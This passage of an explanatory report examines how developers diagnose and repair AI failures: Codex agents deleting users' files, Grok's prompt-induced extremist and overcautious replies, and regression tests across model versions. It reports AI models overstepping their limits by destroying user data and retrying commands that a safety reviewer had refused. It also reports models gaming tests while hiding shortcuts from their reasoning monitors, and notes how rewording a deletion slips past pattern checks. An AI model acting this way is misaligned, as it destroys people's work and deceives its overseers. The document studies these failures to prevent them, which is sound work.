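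OpenAI also had a test for accidental destruction, which it had already run on GPT-5.5 in April. The test gives the model a task in a workspace containing the user's own changes and checks whether the model overwrites them. Sol overwrote them in 17% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 12%. OpenAI didn't say how many cases it used, and reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 775 per model.

Both models scored 44% on a combined measure, which requires the model to finish the task correctly and leave the user's changes alone. OpenAI presented this as matching the earlier model. But the measure counts an unfinished task and a destroyed file as equally bad, even though a user can usually ask the model to try an unfinished task again.

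OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting. It trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without those instructions, partly to make the model more autonomous.

### How a known risk should affect triage

A report is more credible when it matches a risk that has already been documented. By the time Shumer posted, OpenAI had seen the same model destroy work that nobody had told it to touch, so it had little reason to wait for a second report before treating his as probably real.

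But the documented risk doesn't establish the cause. Sol deliberately substituted other targets for the virtual machines it had been given, whereas in the HOME case it apparently tried to delete the right folder and deleted the wrong one. An engineer who treated both as "overeagerness" might tell the model to get confirmation before substituting targets, which wouldn't prevent the HOME mistake.

When damage is permanent, it also makes sense to act before anyone has reproduced the failure. A warning or a temporary block on forced deletions is a small inconvenience compared with losing files. OpenAI acted fairly quickly. According to Vaughan, Codex version 0.144.5, released on the day of Sottiaux's explanation, recognized more forms of forced deletion and gave clearer reasons for rejecting them.

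The developer could have prepared more before the launch. A developer that expects rare deletions can decide in advance how many confirmed losses would make it suspend full access. It can also have the program record the exact command, the folder it resolved to and the permission mode, and keep a copy of that record outside the home directory. Otherwise the deletion may destroy the evidence engineers need to investigate it.

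### Repairs from the prompt to the weights

In July Sottiaux promised to update the developer message (standing instructions to the model), guide more users to safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* and a Renascence summary dated August 20 describe the fixes that followed.

| Layer | Change | What it may not prevent |
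|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME for temporary cleanup | Mistakes that the instruction doesn't name |
| Permissions | Guided users to safer modes; closed an unintended route into full access | Losses in the project folder, or after a user chooses full access |
| Checks on commands | Recognized more forms of forced deletion; verified the target before deleting | Deletions by a script or through a database connection |
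| Weights | Added reinforcement learning against destructive behavior | Mistakes in situations unlike the training tasks |

The third column is an assessment of each method's limits, not a list of failures that OpenAI has reported.

The instruction is the narrowest repair, but an explicit ban may work fairly well on Sol if the model treats whatever isn't explicitly forbidden as allowed. The instruction also partly reverses OpenAI's decision to stop relying on cautious instructions, although it isn't clear how closely the new wording resembles the old.

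Some evidence from a related setting suggests that instructions help. For the GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026, OpenAI tested models in workplace software such as email and project management tools, using ambiguous requests and similar-looking items to induce errors. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests, and in 0.0% when given a policy that told it when to pause for the user's approval. OpenAI did not give the number of tests. If there were 500, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

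A sandbox protects against far more. It blocks the deletion of a home directory whatever led to the command, and because network access is off by default, it also keeps Codex from reaching a production database on another server. But people turn the sandbox off, and it doesn't protect the project folder, because the agent needs to write there.

The new target check matters most for users who keep full access. Vaughan points out that Codex detects dangerous commands by matching known patterns, so a model can get past it by writing a deletion differently. Checking which folder a command will delete is better in principle, because the folder is the same however the command is written. But the check can only work on deletions that Codex recognizes, so it might miss a Python program that removes files while it runs.

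Automatic review can consider more than the target, but it is less predictable. Trębacz and colleagues found that it refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached, including some with irreversible operations. Vaughan cites 96.1%, from a different test that counted refusing any one action in a session as a success. Neither figure measures how often automatic review would catch a wrongly expanded HOME.

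The reviewer has also failed. In April, according to Vaughan, automatic review approved a command that deleted a project. The agent that issued the command was rewriting the project in another programming language and had decided that it was nearly done. (Vaughan names the model as Sol, which wasn't out yet, so it was presumably an earlier one.) On July 13, three days after Shumer's loss, OpenAI had to undo a change to the reviewer's prompt that had altered its policy and behavior.

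A refusal doesn't always stop the model either. In a later test at maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI found that Sol tried to get around automatic review's refusals 5% of the time, mostly by resubmitting a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Retraining is therefore useful even if the other safeguards work well, because it can reduce the number of dangerous commands they have to stop.

### Measuring something rare and destructive

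Sottiaux said that the deletions happened "extremely rarely", but gave no rate. If the true rate was one in 100,000 sessions, OpenAI would need about 300,000 sessions without a deletion, by the usual calculation, to show that the rate had fallen. It can't run that test on customers' files.

Engineers can test for a rare failure in far fewer runs by testing each step separately. Suppose the model redirects HOME in one session out of 1,000 and then deletes the wrong folder one time in 100, which gives the overall rate of one in 100,000. If every test starts just after the model has redirected HOME, about 300 runs without a wrong deletion would show an improvement in the second step. About 3,000 ordinary runs without a redirection would show that the new instruction had improved the first. OpenAI used a similar shortcut when it tested how models respond to automatic review, starting each run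 immediately after a refusal.

These tests can use a simulated computer with a home directory full of dummy files. After each run, a program lists the missing files. The tasks should include legitimate cleanups, because otherwise a model that never deletes anything would get a perfect score.

The target check is ordinary code, so engineers can test most of it without a model. They can test that it blocks the real home directory when the path is written in many different ways, and that it allows temporary folders. A single wrong result reveals a bug. The command from Shumer's case would also make a good regression test.

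To test the model itself, engineers could run OpenAI's deployment simulation on the reported sessions, starting just before the cleanup. OpenAI already uses this method on its employees' coding sessions, with another model simulating the results of commands. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose Sol's simulated one 42% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%, so the simulation is fairly realistic. But it covers only the model's final turn, and a cleanup error may depend on a variable that the model changed many turns earlier.

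In the September card, OpenAI reports such a comparison on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's continuations at severity 3 or above (0.135%) and 34 of GPT-6 Astra's (0.063%). That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Astra's reasoning more often showed signs that it suspected a test (9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol), but excluding all such cases gave a similar result.

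This comparison is limited evidence about deleted files. The flags also cover misbehavior such as disabling monitoring or uploading private data, and the four examples OpenAI published for Astra all involve excessive access or a bypassed safeguard, not deletion. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of the August repair. OpenAI notes that scores for older models may come from later versions, so the Sol in these tests may or may not have had the new training.

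Counting blocked commands would provide evidence from real use. Each time the target check stops Codex from deleting a home directory, OpenAI could record the event without recording any of the user's files. If the check blocked 40 attempts per million sessions before the retraining and four afterwards, the model would have improved. If the number stayed at 40, only the check would be making users safer. OpenAI would have to inspect a sample of the blocked commands for false alarms and keep asking about losses, since the count leaves out deletions that bypass the check. Neither Daily News nor Renascence gives such a count or any failure rate after the repair.

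### Similar losses with other models

Users had reported large deletions four months before GPT-5.6. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), someone using GPT-5.4 with full access wrote that on March 7 files had vanished from a project, the desktop and several other folders. Another user said that Codex, when asked to remove unnecessary files from a project, began deleting files across the whole C: drive and erased about 700 GB. A third found 240 GB missing from a D: drive. They had turned on full access because Codex couldn't create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts.

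These are individual accounts, and nobody has publicly confirmed their causes. At least the last one probably wasn't the HOME error, because a D: drive doesn't normally contain the home directory. Like the July cases, the reports involve an agent with wide permissions that deleted far more than the task required. Tibo and the Codex team had also noted a similar but milder problem in October 2025, when the model sometimes deleted files to recreate them.

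Reports continued after the August repair. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, filed in November 2026, a user called lasertiger blames Codex for more than $10,000 in costs. The user was running GPT-6 Sol, so the better scores of GPT-6 Astra, a different model, don't directly apply. The files for systemd, the software that starts and manages services on many Linux computers, are mostly outside the home directory. A rule about HOME would not have protected them, and a check for deleted home directories alone would not have detected the damage.

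Even if this account is accurate, the HOME repair may still have worked. OpenAI could test that repair and close those reports while still treating unauthorized destruction by agents as an open problem. To tell the two problems apart, it would have to record the command and target behind each loss, because users will describe both in much the same way.

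## Changing the instructions or retraining the model: Grok and Gemini

OpenAI responded to the file deletions with new instructions, checks on commands and retraining within a few weeks, so its account doesn't show how much each one helped. Two other cases separate the remedies more clearly. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repaired its chatbot Grok several times, mostly by editing its instructions. In October 2026 Google described a small training run in which a mistake changed what the model was penalized for, and therefore what it learned.

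### Grok's off-topic answers in May 2025

Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag @grok in a post to get a public reply from the chatbot. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, regardless of what users had asked. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes one such reply to a picture of a dog and another to a question about a baseball player. When users objected, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject.

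xAI's explanation was that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Gruber (2025) quotes the statement and points out that it doesn't say who. xAI restored the earlier prompt, and by May 21 Grok was answering questions about South Africa from mainstream academic sources. Grok itself told users that it had instructions to treat the "genocide" as real even in unrelated conversations. That fits the replies, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* rightly treats the chatbot as an unreliable witness.

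On May 15 Grok questioned whether six million Jews died in the Holocaust, on the grounds that the figure came from "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests that the new line's instruction to doubt mainstream accounts, meant for answers about South Africa, may also have affected this one. xAI has not confirmed a connection.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, review changes to them more strictly and have staff monitor Grok around the clock. Users had already found a problem by reading Grok's prompt in February. According to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025), they noticed a line telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", and xAI removed it immediately.

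However, Grok's answers about the two men stayed softer after the line was deleted. In tests in April it still didn't repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The model's weights or its search results may have changed in the meantime. Deleting a line from the prompt restores the old behavior only if everything else has stayed the same.

### Eleven old instructions in July

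Over the first weekend of July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other code began adding outdated instructions to the bot's input. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes unprovoked. Staff noticed the replies that morning, and the update was live for 16 hours, according to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m.

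*Groks instructies*, a copy of the full statement, lists eleven added instructions. Several sound harmless, such as replying in the language of the post or leaving out links. xAI used ablation to find the three that did the damage:

- one said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response;
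- a third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

The instruction about tone shows how the surrounding text can outweigh the rest of a prompt. Following an instruction that would make Grok chatty in a thread about recipes meant writing something close to an extremist reply in a thread of extremist posts. xAI found that Grok gave the earlier posts in such a thread priority over its core values.

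A test on ordinary posts can easily miss a failure like this. Suppose one thread in 1,000 is extremist, and Grok writes a hateful reply in 40% of those threads and never elsewhere. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen threads would produce no hateful replies 67% of the time. A test on ten extremist threads would produce at least one 99.4% of the time.

xAI's check on the repair was therefore a sensible one. After deleting the block, it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, along with other tests of the whole system. It didn't publish how many threads it used or how often Grok failed before and after. The threads were also the ones people had already reported, so outsiders can't tell how well the repair worked on others.

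There is also some doubt about xAI's diagnosis. NPR linked the outburst to the weekend's "politically incorrect" line, which xAI's statement doesn't mention. The timing supports xAI's explanation, because the worst replies came within a day of the code update. But the weekend line and the old block pushed the model in the same direction, and they may have done more damage together than either would have alone. If xAI left the weekend line in place during its ablations, it would have found the same three causes whether or not that line contributed. xAI could have checked by removing the weekend line and keeping the old block.

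The controls promised in May offered little protection here. A code update added the instructions, so someone reading the published prompt would presumably not have seen them. It is more useful to check the complete text that reaches the model, as the Codex team did in October 2025 when it compared raw tokens from different versions.

### "MechaHitler" again, in Grok 4

Deleting the instructions didn't remove what people had written online about Grok's posts. Grok 4, which came out the same week, has no surname. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the viral meme and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on an issue, it looked up the opinions of Musk or xAI. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the prompt contained no instruction to do this, and that Grok 4 didn't look up Musk's views when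 asked about the best type of mango.

This time xAI had no bad instruction to delete, so it added new ones, which Willison (2025) quotes. One requires answers to "stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another tells the model to avoid searching, and not to trust what other people have written online, when a question is about Grok's identity, behavior or preferences. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because some users had told Grok to search anyway.

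Read literally, the longer version would stop Grok from looking up even accurate news reports when a user asks what it posted on July 8, because that is a question about its behavior. This is overcorrection, a fix that also suppresses acceptable behavior. xAI had done something similar in February, after users reported that Grok 3 named Donald Trump first when asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. The Decoder reports that xAI quickly added a prompt that kept Grok from commenting on death-penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once it understood the cause. Until then, Grok could also refuse ordinary questions about such cases.

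Grok may also have remained too ready to go along with users after the July repair. Musk said at the time that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* describes another episode, in which Grok praised Musk to an absurd degree and Musk again said that users had manipulated it. PC Gamer suspects that Musk had made Grok more flattering. But if Musk's explanation is right, the weakness was in the model, and deleting text from the prompt would not have removed it.

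### How far a prompt repair reaches

A developer can edit a prompt quickly, without retraining the model, and can undo the edit just as quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI used a prompt edit as a stopgap against its model's flattery.

Changing the instructions can have a large effect on a model's answers. The New York Times put 41 political questions from an opinion survey to Grok through its API, using prompts that xAI had published at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports how Grok answered when asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics, but with the July 6 prompt, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

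By July 11, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mostly on the economy and government. But about a third had moved to the left, many on abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So a few general sentences changed answers on dozens of subjects, and not all in the same direction, which a developer will miss by checking only the question that prompted a complaint.

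Prompt lines also affect one another. Anthropic's limit on message length, for instance, caused problems in combination with other changes to the prompt. Eleven lines form 55 pairs and 40 lines form 780, so nobody can test every pair each time someone adds a sentence.

Finally, a prompt affects only the requests that include it. In July, that limited the harm. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, because the bad instructions were only in the X bot. The Times also tested a business version of Grok without xAI's prompt, and its answers were much more neutral. But when the fault is in the model's weights, changing the developer's prompt doesn't protect companies that build their own products on the model. They don't get the new instruction and may not know that they need one.

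### How retraining on a reported failure works

Retraining changes the weights, so the fix applies wherever the new model is used. One way to retrain a model is to use corrected examples. For the surname problem, someone at xAI could write the answer that Grok should have given, such as "I don't have one", and train the model to give that answer a higher probability. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the model writes it 9% of the time. If training raises the first two to 0.9, the model writes it about 73% of the time.

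The other way is to change the rewards in reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did when it scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy during training. The developer doesn't have to write the right answer but does need a grader that can identify it.

The most obvious risk of training on corrected examples is that the model learns to handle little beyond the reported wording. A model trained on "What is your surname?" may still search the web when someone asks it to sign a letter with its full name. Adding paraphrases helps with other wordings of the same question, but it probably helps less with different requests that lead to the same mistake. Developers should therefore keep some of those requests out of training and use them to test the model.

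Training can also overcorrect, and a developer who measures only the original failure won't notice. The safety tests in Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* count both unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. Suppose 50 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones look much alike, and a repair cuts unsafe answers from 10% to 2% but raises mistaken refusals from 3% to 8%. The repair prevents four unsafe answers and causes 50 more refusals of legitimate questions. That may be worth it if the unsafe answers explain how to make a weapon, but probably not if they are only mildly rude.

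Training can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of the training. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained on invented tasks to take shortcuts that earned a good score but did minor harm. The rate of successful shortcuts on tasks involving serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Even when the training tasks included no oversight, the rate of shortcuts that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

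The researchers were teaching a fault rather than repairing one, and their tasks were all similar in structure, which makes the fault more likely to spread to other behavior. Still, the result suggests a risk in training on user feedback. If users give a thumbs-up to a coding assistant that only appears to have fixed their program, a developer who trains on those ratings may be teaching it more serious misbehavior as well as small deceptions.

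### The penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Changing a reward can also teach a model to hide a failure. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that penalized the model for earning the reward without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected results. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

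Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures, which come from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that are typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

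The table converts these percentages to counts so they are easier to compare. It starts from 1,000 shortcuts and assumes that the 26% rise in typical features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts.

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |

An engineer who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have reported a 61% improvement. One who counted the shortcuts that the model admitted would have reported a 10% improvement. Either check would have passed the change as a fix, although the model was cheating more. (The gap between 61% and 10% probably means that the model used fewer such words even when it did mention a shortcut.)

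A simple example shows how a penalty could do this. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct solution or an undetected shortcut, and nothing for a failed attempt or a detected shortcut. An honest attempt succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. A grader that can read the model's reasoning detects 90% of the shortcuts mentioned there and 30% of the others. A mentioned shortcut then earns 0.1 on average and an unmentioned one earns 0.7, so training favors taking shortcuts without mentioning them. If the grader instead sees only the code and detects 80% of all shortcuts, either kind earns 0.2 and an honest attempt earns the most.

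Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because models often learn more shortcuts as training continues. In *Steering RL Training*, a small Qwen model with no penalty learned to overwrite the function that checked its programs in every observed run. This took about 80 to 100 training steps, and the model ended up cheating 79% of the time.

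Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The reasoning is useful for diagnosis only as long as the model has no incentive to clean it up. The model admitted 88.8% of its shortcuts at the start of this run but only 63.6% at the end, so even someone who spotted every admission would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts by then.

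When a user reports that a coding assistant cheated, the practical response is for the developer to measure cheating in the finished work. A program can check whether the assistant changed the test files and run the finished code against tests the model never saw. The results don't depend on whether the model admits to cheating.

### Prompts and training compared

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarizes an Anthropic experiment that comes fairly close to comparing the two kinds of repair. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about shortcuts, then trained it in real coding environments. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Preventing the cheating, varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting" all worked against this wider misbehavior.

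In inoculation prompting, developers change the training instructions to tell the model that taking the shortcut is acceptable in this setting, so the model can learn the shortcut without also learning to break rules in general. They can then leave that instruction out of the finished product because its effect is in the weights.

A later reproduction by Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) gave less clear results. It used four open models, with 7 to 120 billion weights, on programming-contest problems. The models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior appeared only in some models and runs, which makes a remedy hard to evaluate. The team also found that a common training penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier version, could make the written reasoning unfaithful. Google's accident involved a different penalty but had a somewhat similar result.

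*Steering RL Training* sets a useful standard for such comparisons. It tests methods that include penalizing the answers a monitor flags as cheating and removing those answers from training. For a method to succeed, the model must cheat no more than in a baseline run and solve at least as many problems. Without the second requirement, a method could look good because the model had stopped attempting problems.

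These experiments compare ways of training. The best evidence on adding instructions to a finished model is still OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in workplace software. In that test, the model stopped taking destructive actions once it had a written policy on when to ask for approval. The test doesn't show how well retraining would have worked on the same tasks, or how well the policy would work in a long session full of other text.

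### Choosing a repair

An external filter is a separate program or model that checks a model's output before it takes effect. The command checks that OpenAI added after the file deletions are one example. On July 8, Grok's account posted that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like another example, although the company's later list of repairs doesn't mention this step.

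A filter can block bad replies whatever caused them, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of a million replies are hateful, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 hateful replies and 9,990 harmless ones, and lets 50 hateful ones through. That may be acceptable for a few days if the model would otherwise praise Hitler. It would be a poor remedy for flattery, which is harder to recognize and does less damage per reply. A filter also can't supply something that is missing, such as an assistant's memory of its plan.

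The cases suggest the following order of decisions:

1. If the failure is doing serious or permanent harm, block it first, before anyone knows the cause. Use a filter if a program can recognize the bad output, and otherwise switch off the feature, as xAI did in July.
2. If the failure began with a known change, undo that change. This applies equally to a prompt, a piece of code and a set of weights, provided that the earlier version was acceptable.
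3. If there is nothing to undo, add a prompt line as a temporary repair. Test it in the kind of conversation where the failure occurred, and on harmless requests that it might block.
4. Retrain if the failure also occurs without the developer's prompt, if it keeps returning in new wordings, or if many customers reach the model by other routes. Keep the temporary repair in place until the new model has passed its tests.

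A line in the prompt is enough when the desired behavior is specific to one product, such as the length of a reply on X. It is less suitable when developers have to keep adding exceptions. By that standard, xAI's line about Grok's surname was a reasonable first response, and the addition of "even when asked" was an early sign that the model needed training on questions about itself.

After retraining, the developer has to decide whether the temporary line can go. Testing the new model with the line still in place can't answer that, because the line may be doing all the work. The developer needs all four combinations of old and new weights with and without the line, on the same unseen cases. Here is an invented result:

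| Failure rate | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 10% | 4% |
| New weights | 1% | 1% |

In this example, the line helped the old model but doesn't help the new one, so the developer can delete it, which also removes any overcorrection it caused. If the new model failed 3% of the time without the line, it would make sense to keep the line for now. Distinguishing a 3% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 765 independent runs of each combination, which is feasible for most chatbot failures.

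## Failures that return in a new model version

A new model version can still have an old failure, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblins, or bring back one that an earlier fix had removed. The best-known attempt to measure changes between versions dates from 2023, when many regular users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had got worse since its release that March.

### What the prime-number test measured

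Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first edition, they asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* and others repeated this result.

The study's 500 numbers were all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks without doing any arithmetic. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's default answer had changed and that the study offered no evidence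 of lost ability.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou published a revised version of their paper in October 2023 that used 500 primes and 500 randomly chosen composites. The table shows the share of each that GPT-4 identified correctly, calculated from their figures.

| GPT-4 version | Primes | Composites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

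The June row supports the critics, because a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50% on a balanced test. The March row fits their account less well, since that version recognized most of the composites. The two teams probably got different results because they tested different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of randomly chosen composites are even. The March version could apparently recognize composites with small factors but not those with only large ones.

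The prompt's instruction to think step by step raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March. In June it made almost no difference, because the model skipped the steps and gave answers that averaged four characters. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the June version skip the steps, but argued that the March version had only appeared to do the divisions. The 24-point gain suggests that the written steps did help, at least with easy numbers.

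The June version might have done better with a different prompt, so it may still have had the ability. But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, that doesn't much help a company whose product depends on the old prompt. The study's programming test raised the same problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10% on 50 tasks, but the critics pointed out that the newer version was adding text around the code. Scoring the code and the format separately would have been more informative.

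The main lesson for test design is to include cases where each possible answer is correct, and to report a separate score for each kind of case. This matters for tests built from complaints, because complaints tend to be about one kind of error. If users complain that a chatbot refuses harmless requests, they will send in harmless requests, and a model that never refuses anything would pass a test made only of those.

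### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. For example, a new version could raise accuracy from 80% to 84% on the same 1,000 test cases and still fail 60 cases that the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
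| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 100 cases and breaks 60, for a net gain of 40. Someone who relies on one of the 60 will report that the model has got worse, which is true for their work.

The choice of cases can even determine whether the score rises or falls. If the developer had kept only the 800 cases that used to pass, the score would have fallen from 100% to 92.5%, but with only the 200 that used to fail, it would have risen from 0% to 50%. A collection of old user complaints consists mostly of cases that used to fail, so it tends to make a new version look better than it is.

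Researchers calculate the negative flip rate either as a share of all cases, which here gives 6%, or as a share of the cases the old version got right, which gives 7.5%.

### How often updates break working cases

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured negative flips in five updates of small open models. The rates below are shares of the old version's correct answers.

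| Test | Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Grade-school math | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% |

A large gain in accuracy clearly doesn't rule out many negative flips. But some flips on multiple-choice tests are only lucky guesses that the new version failed to repeat. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many, on the assumption that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. If the old version's accuracy is a and the new version's is b, the expected share of flips due to luck is

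(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

Qwen's accuracy on the ten-option exam questions rose from 41.5% to 43.6%. The formula gives 3.7% as the share of questions that could flip by luck, or about 110 of the 3,000. That is a bit under a third of the 365 flips that occurred.

Running each question several times gives a more direct check. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 exam questions to the old and new versions of two models, ten times each. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5. It did better on 306 questions and worse on 254, in each case by more than measurement error would explain. The median change on these questions was nine runs out of ten. Qwen 3 was better at economics, physics and psychology but worse at law, so a lawyer might have been right to report a decline even though the average score rose.

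Cacioli also tested how well a single run at a temperature of zero detects such changes in the other pair, Llama 3 and 3.1. The single run missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the questions it flagged had not. A developer who lists negative flips from one run of each version should therefore rerun those cases before trying to fix them.

Those models are small and fairly old. For newer commercial models, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the prompts fixed and had successive versions grade how relevant a text was to a search query. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of the grades went from right to wrong. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, 28.0% did. (The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades. But accuracy fell by more than 20 points,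 which is only possible if it is a share of all grades.)

The effect of the update depended on the prompt, so the same update could make one product much worse and improve another. On one of the two datasets, GPT-5 Mini agreed exactly with the human graders 35.6% of the time, down from 55.8% before the update. With a different prompt, which broke the judgment into a list of questions, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%.

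Correct answers can also get worse in ways that a right-or-wrong score doesn't measure. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared code from pairs of models on correctness, quality and speed. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at including the libraries and definitions its code needed, and GPT-4o mini's programs had execution times up to 80% worse than GPT-4o's.

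### Training a new version to keep old answers

One way to reduce negative flips is to have the new model learn from the old one. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) took a new model they had already adapted to a task and trained its adapter, a small set of added weights, a second time. During this training, they pushed the model's probabilities toward the old model's whenever it predicted the wrong next token, and otherwise toward those the new model had produced before the second round.

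In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this method cut negative flips on one multiple-choice test from 10.3% to 6.1% of all questions and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. It helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate. Phi 1.5 was a much bigger improvement over Phi 1, and in that update the method removed only about 1–5% of the flips on the multiple-choice tests. In one other update, the flips increased. The method also needs separate training for each task, so it suits a company with one narrow product better than the developer of a general chatbot.

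*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports fewer negative flips without a loss of overall accuracy, but its results are for image classifiers. Merging models by combining their weights takes less compute than retraining, but Harmon and colleagues found that it did not reliably prevent forgetting.

Another approach is to keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu sent the old model the riskiest 10% of requests, judged by signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer. In their best case, this caught 29.4% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it caught 30.8% but brought no net gain in accuracy, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They picked the signals after seeing the results, so a developer should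 expect to do somewhat worse. The developer would also have to pay to run two models.

None of this work shows that a developer can replace a large general model without breaking anything, so developers still need tests that detect when an old failure returns.

### Turning a report into a lasting test

Suppose a user pastes a French rental contract into a chatbot, asks in English when the deposit is due back, and gets the answer in French. An engineer could turn the complaint into a regression test like this:

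1. **Remove private data.** Replace the names, addresses and amounts with invented ones of similar length. Then check that the failure still occurs.
2. **Keep the context.** Save the whole contract, the earlier messages, the system prompt, the settings and the model version. The question about the deposit probably wouldn't trigger the failure by itself.
3. **Write a scoring rule.** The explanation must be in English, but it may quote the contract in French. Write a sample answer that should pass, and check that it does.
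4. **Add variants.** Use other languages, documents and questions. Include opposite cases, such as a user who writes in French about an English contract.
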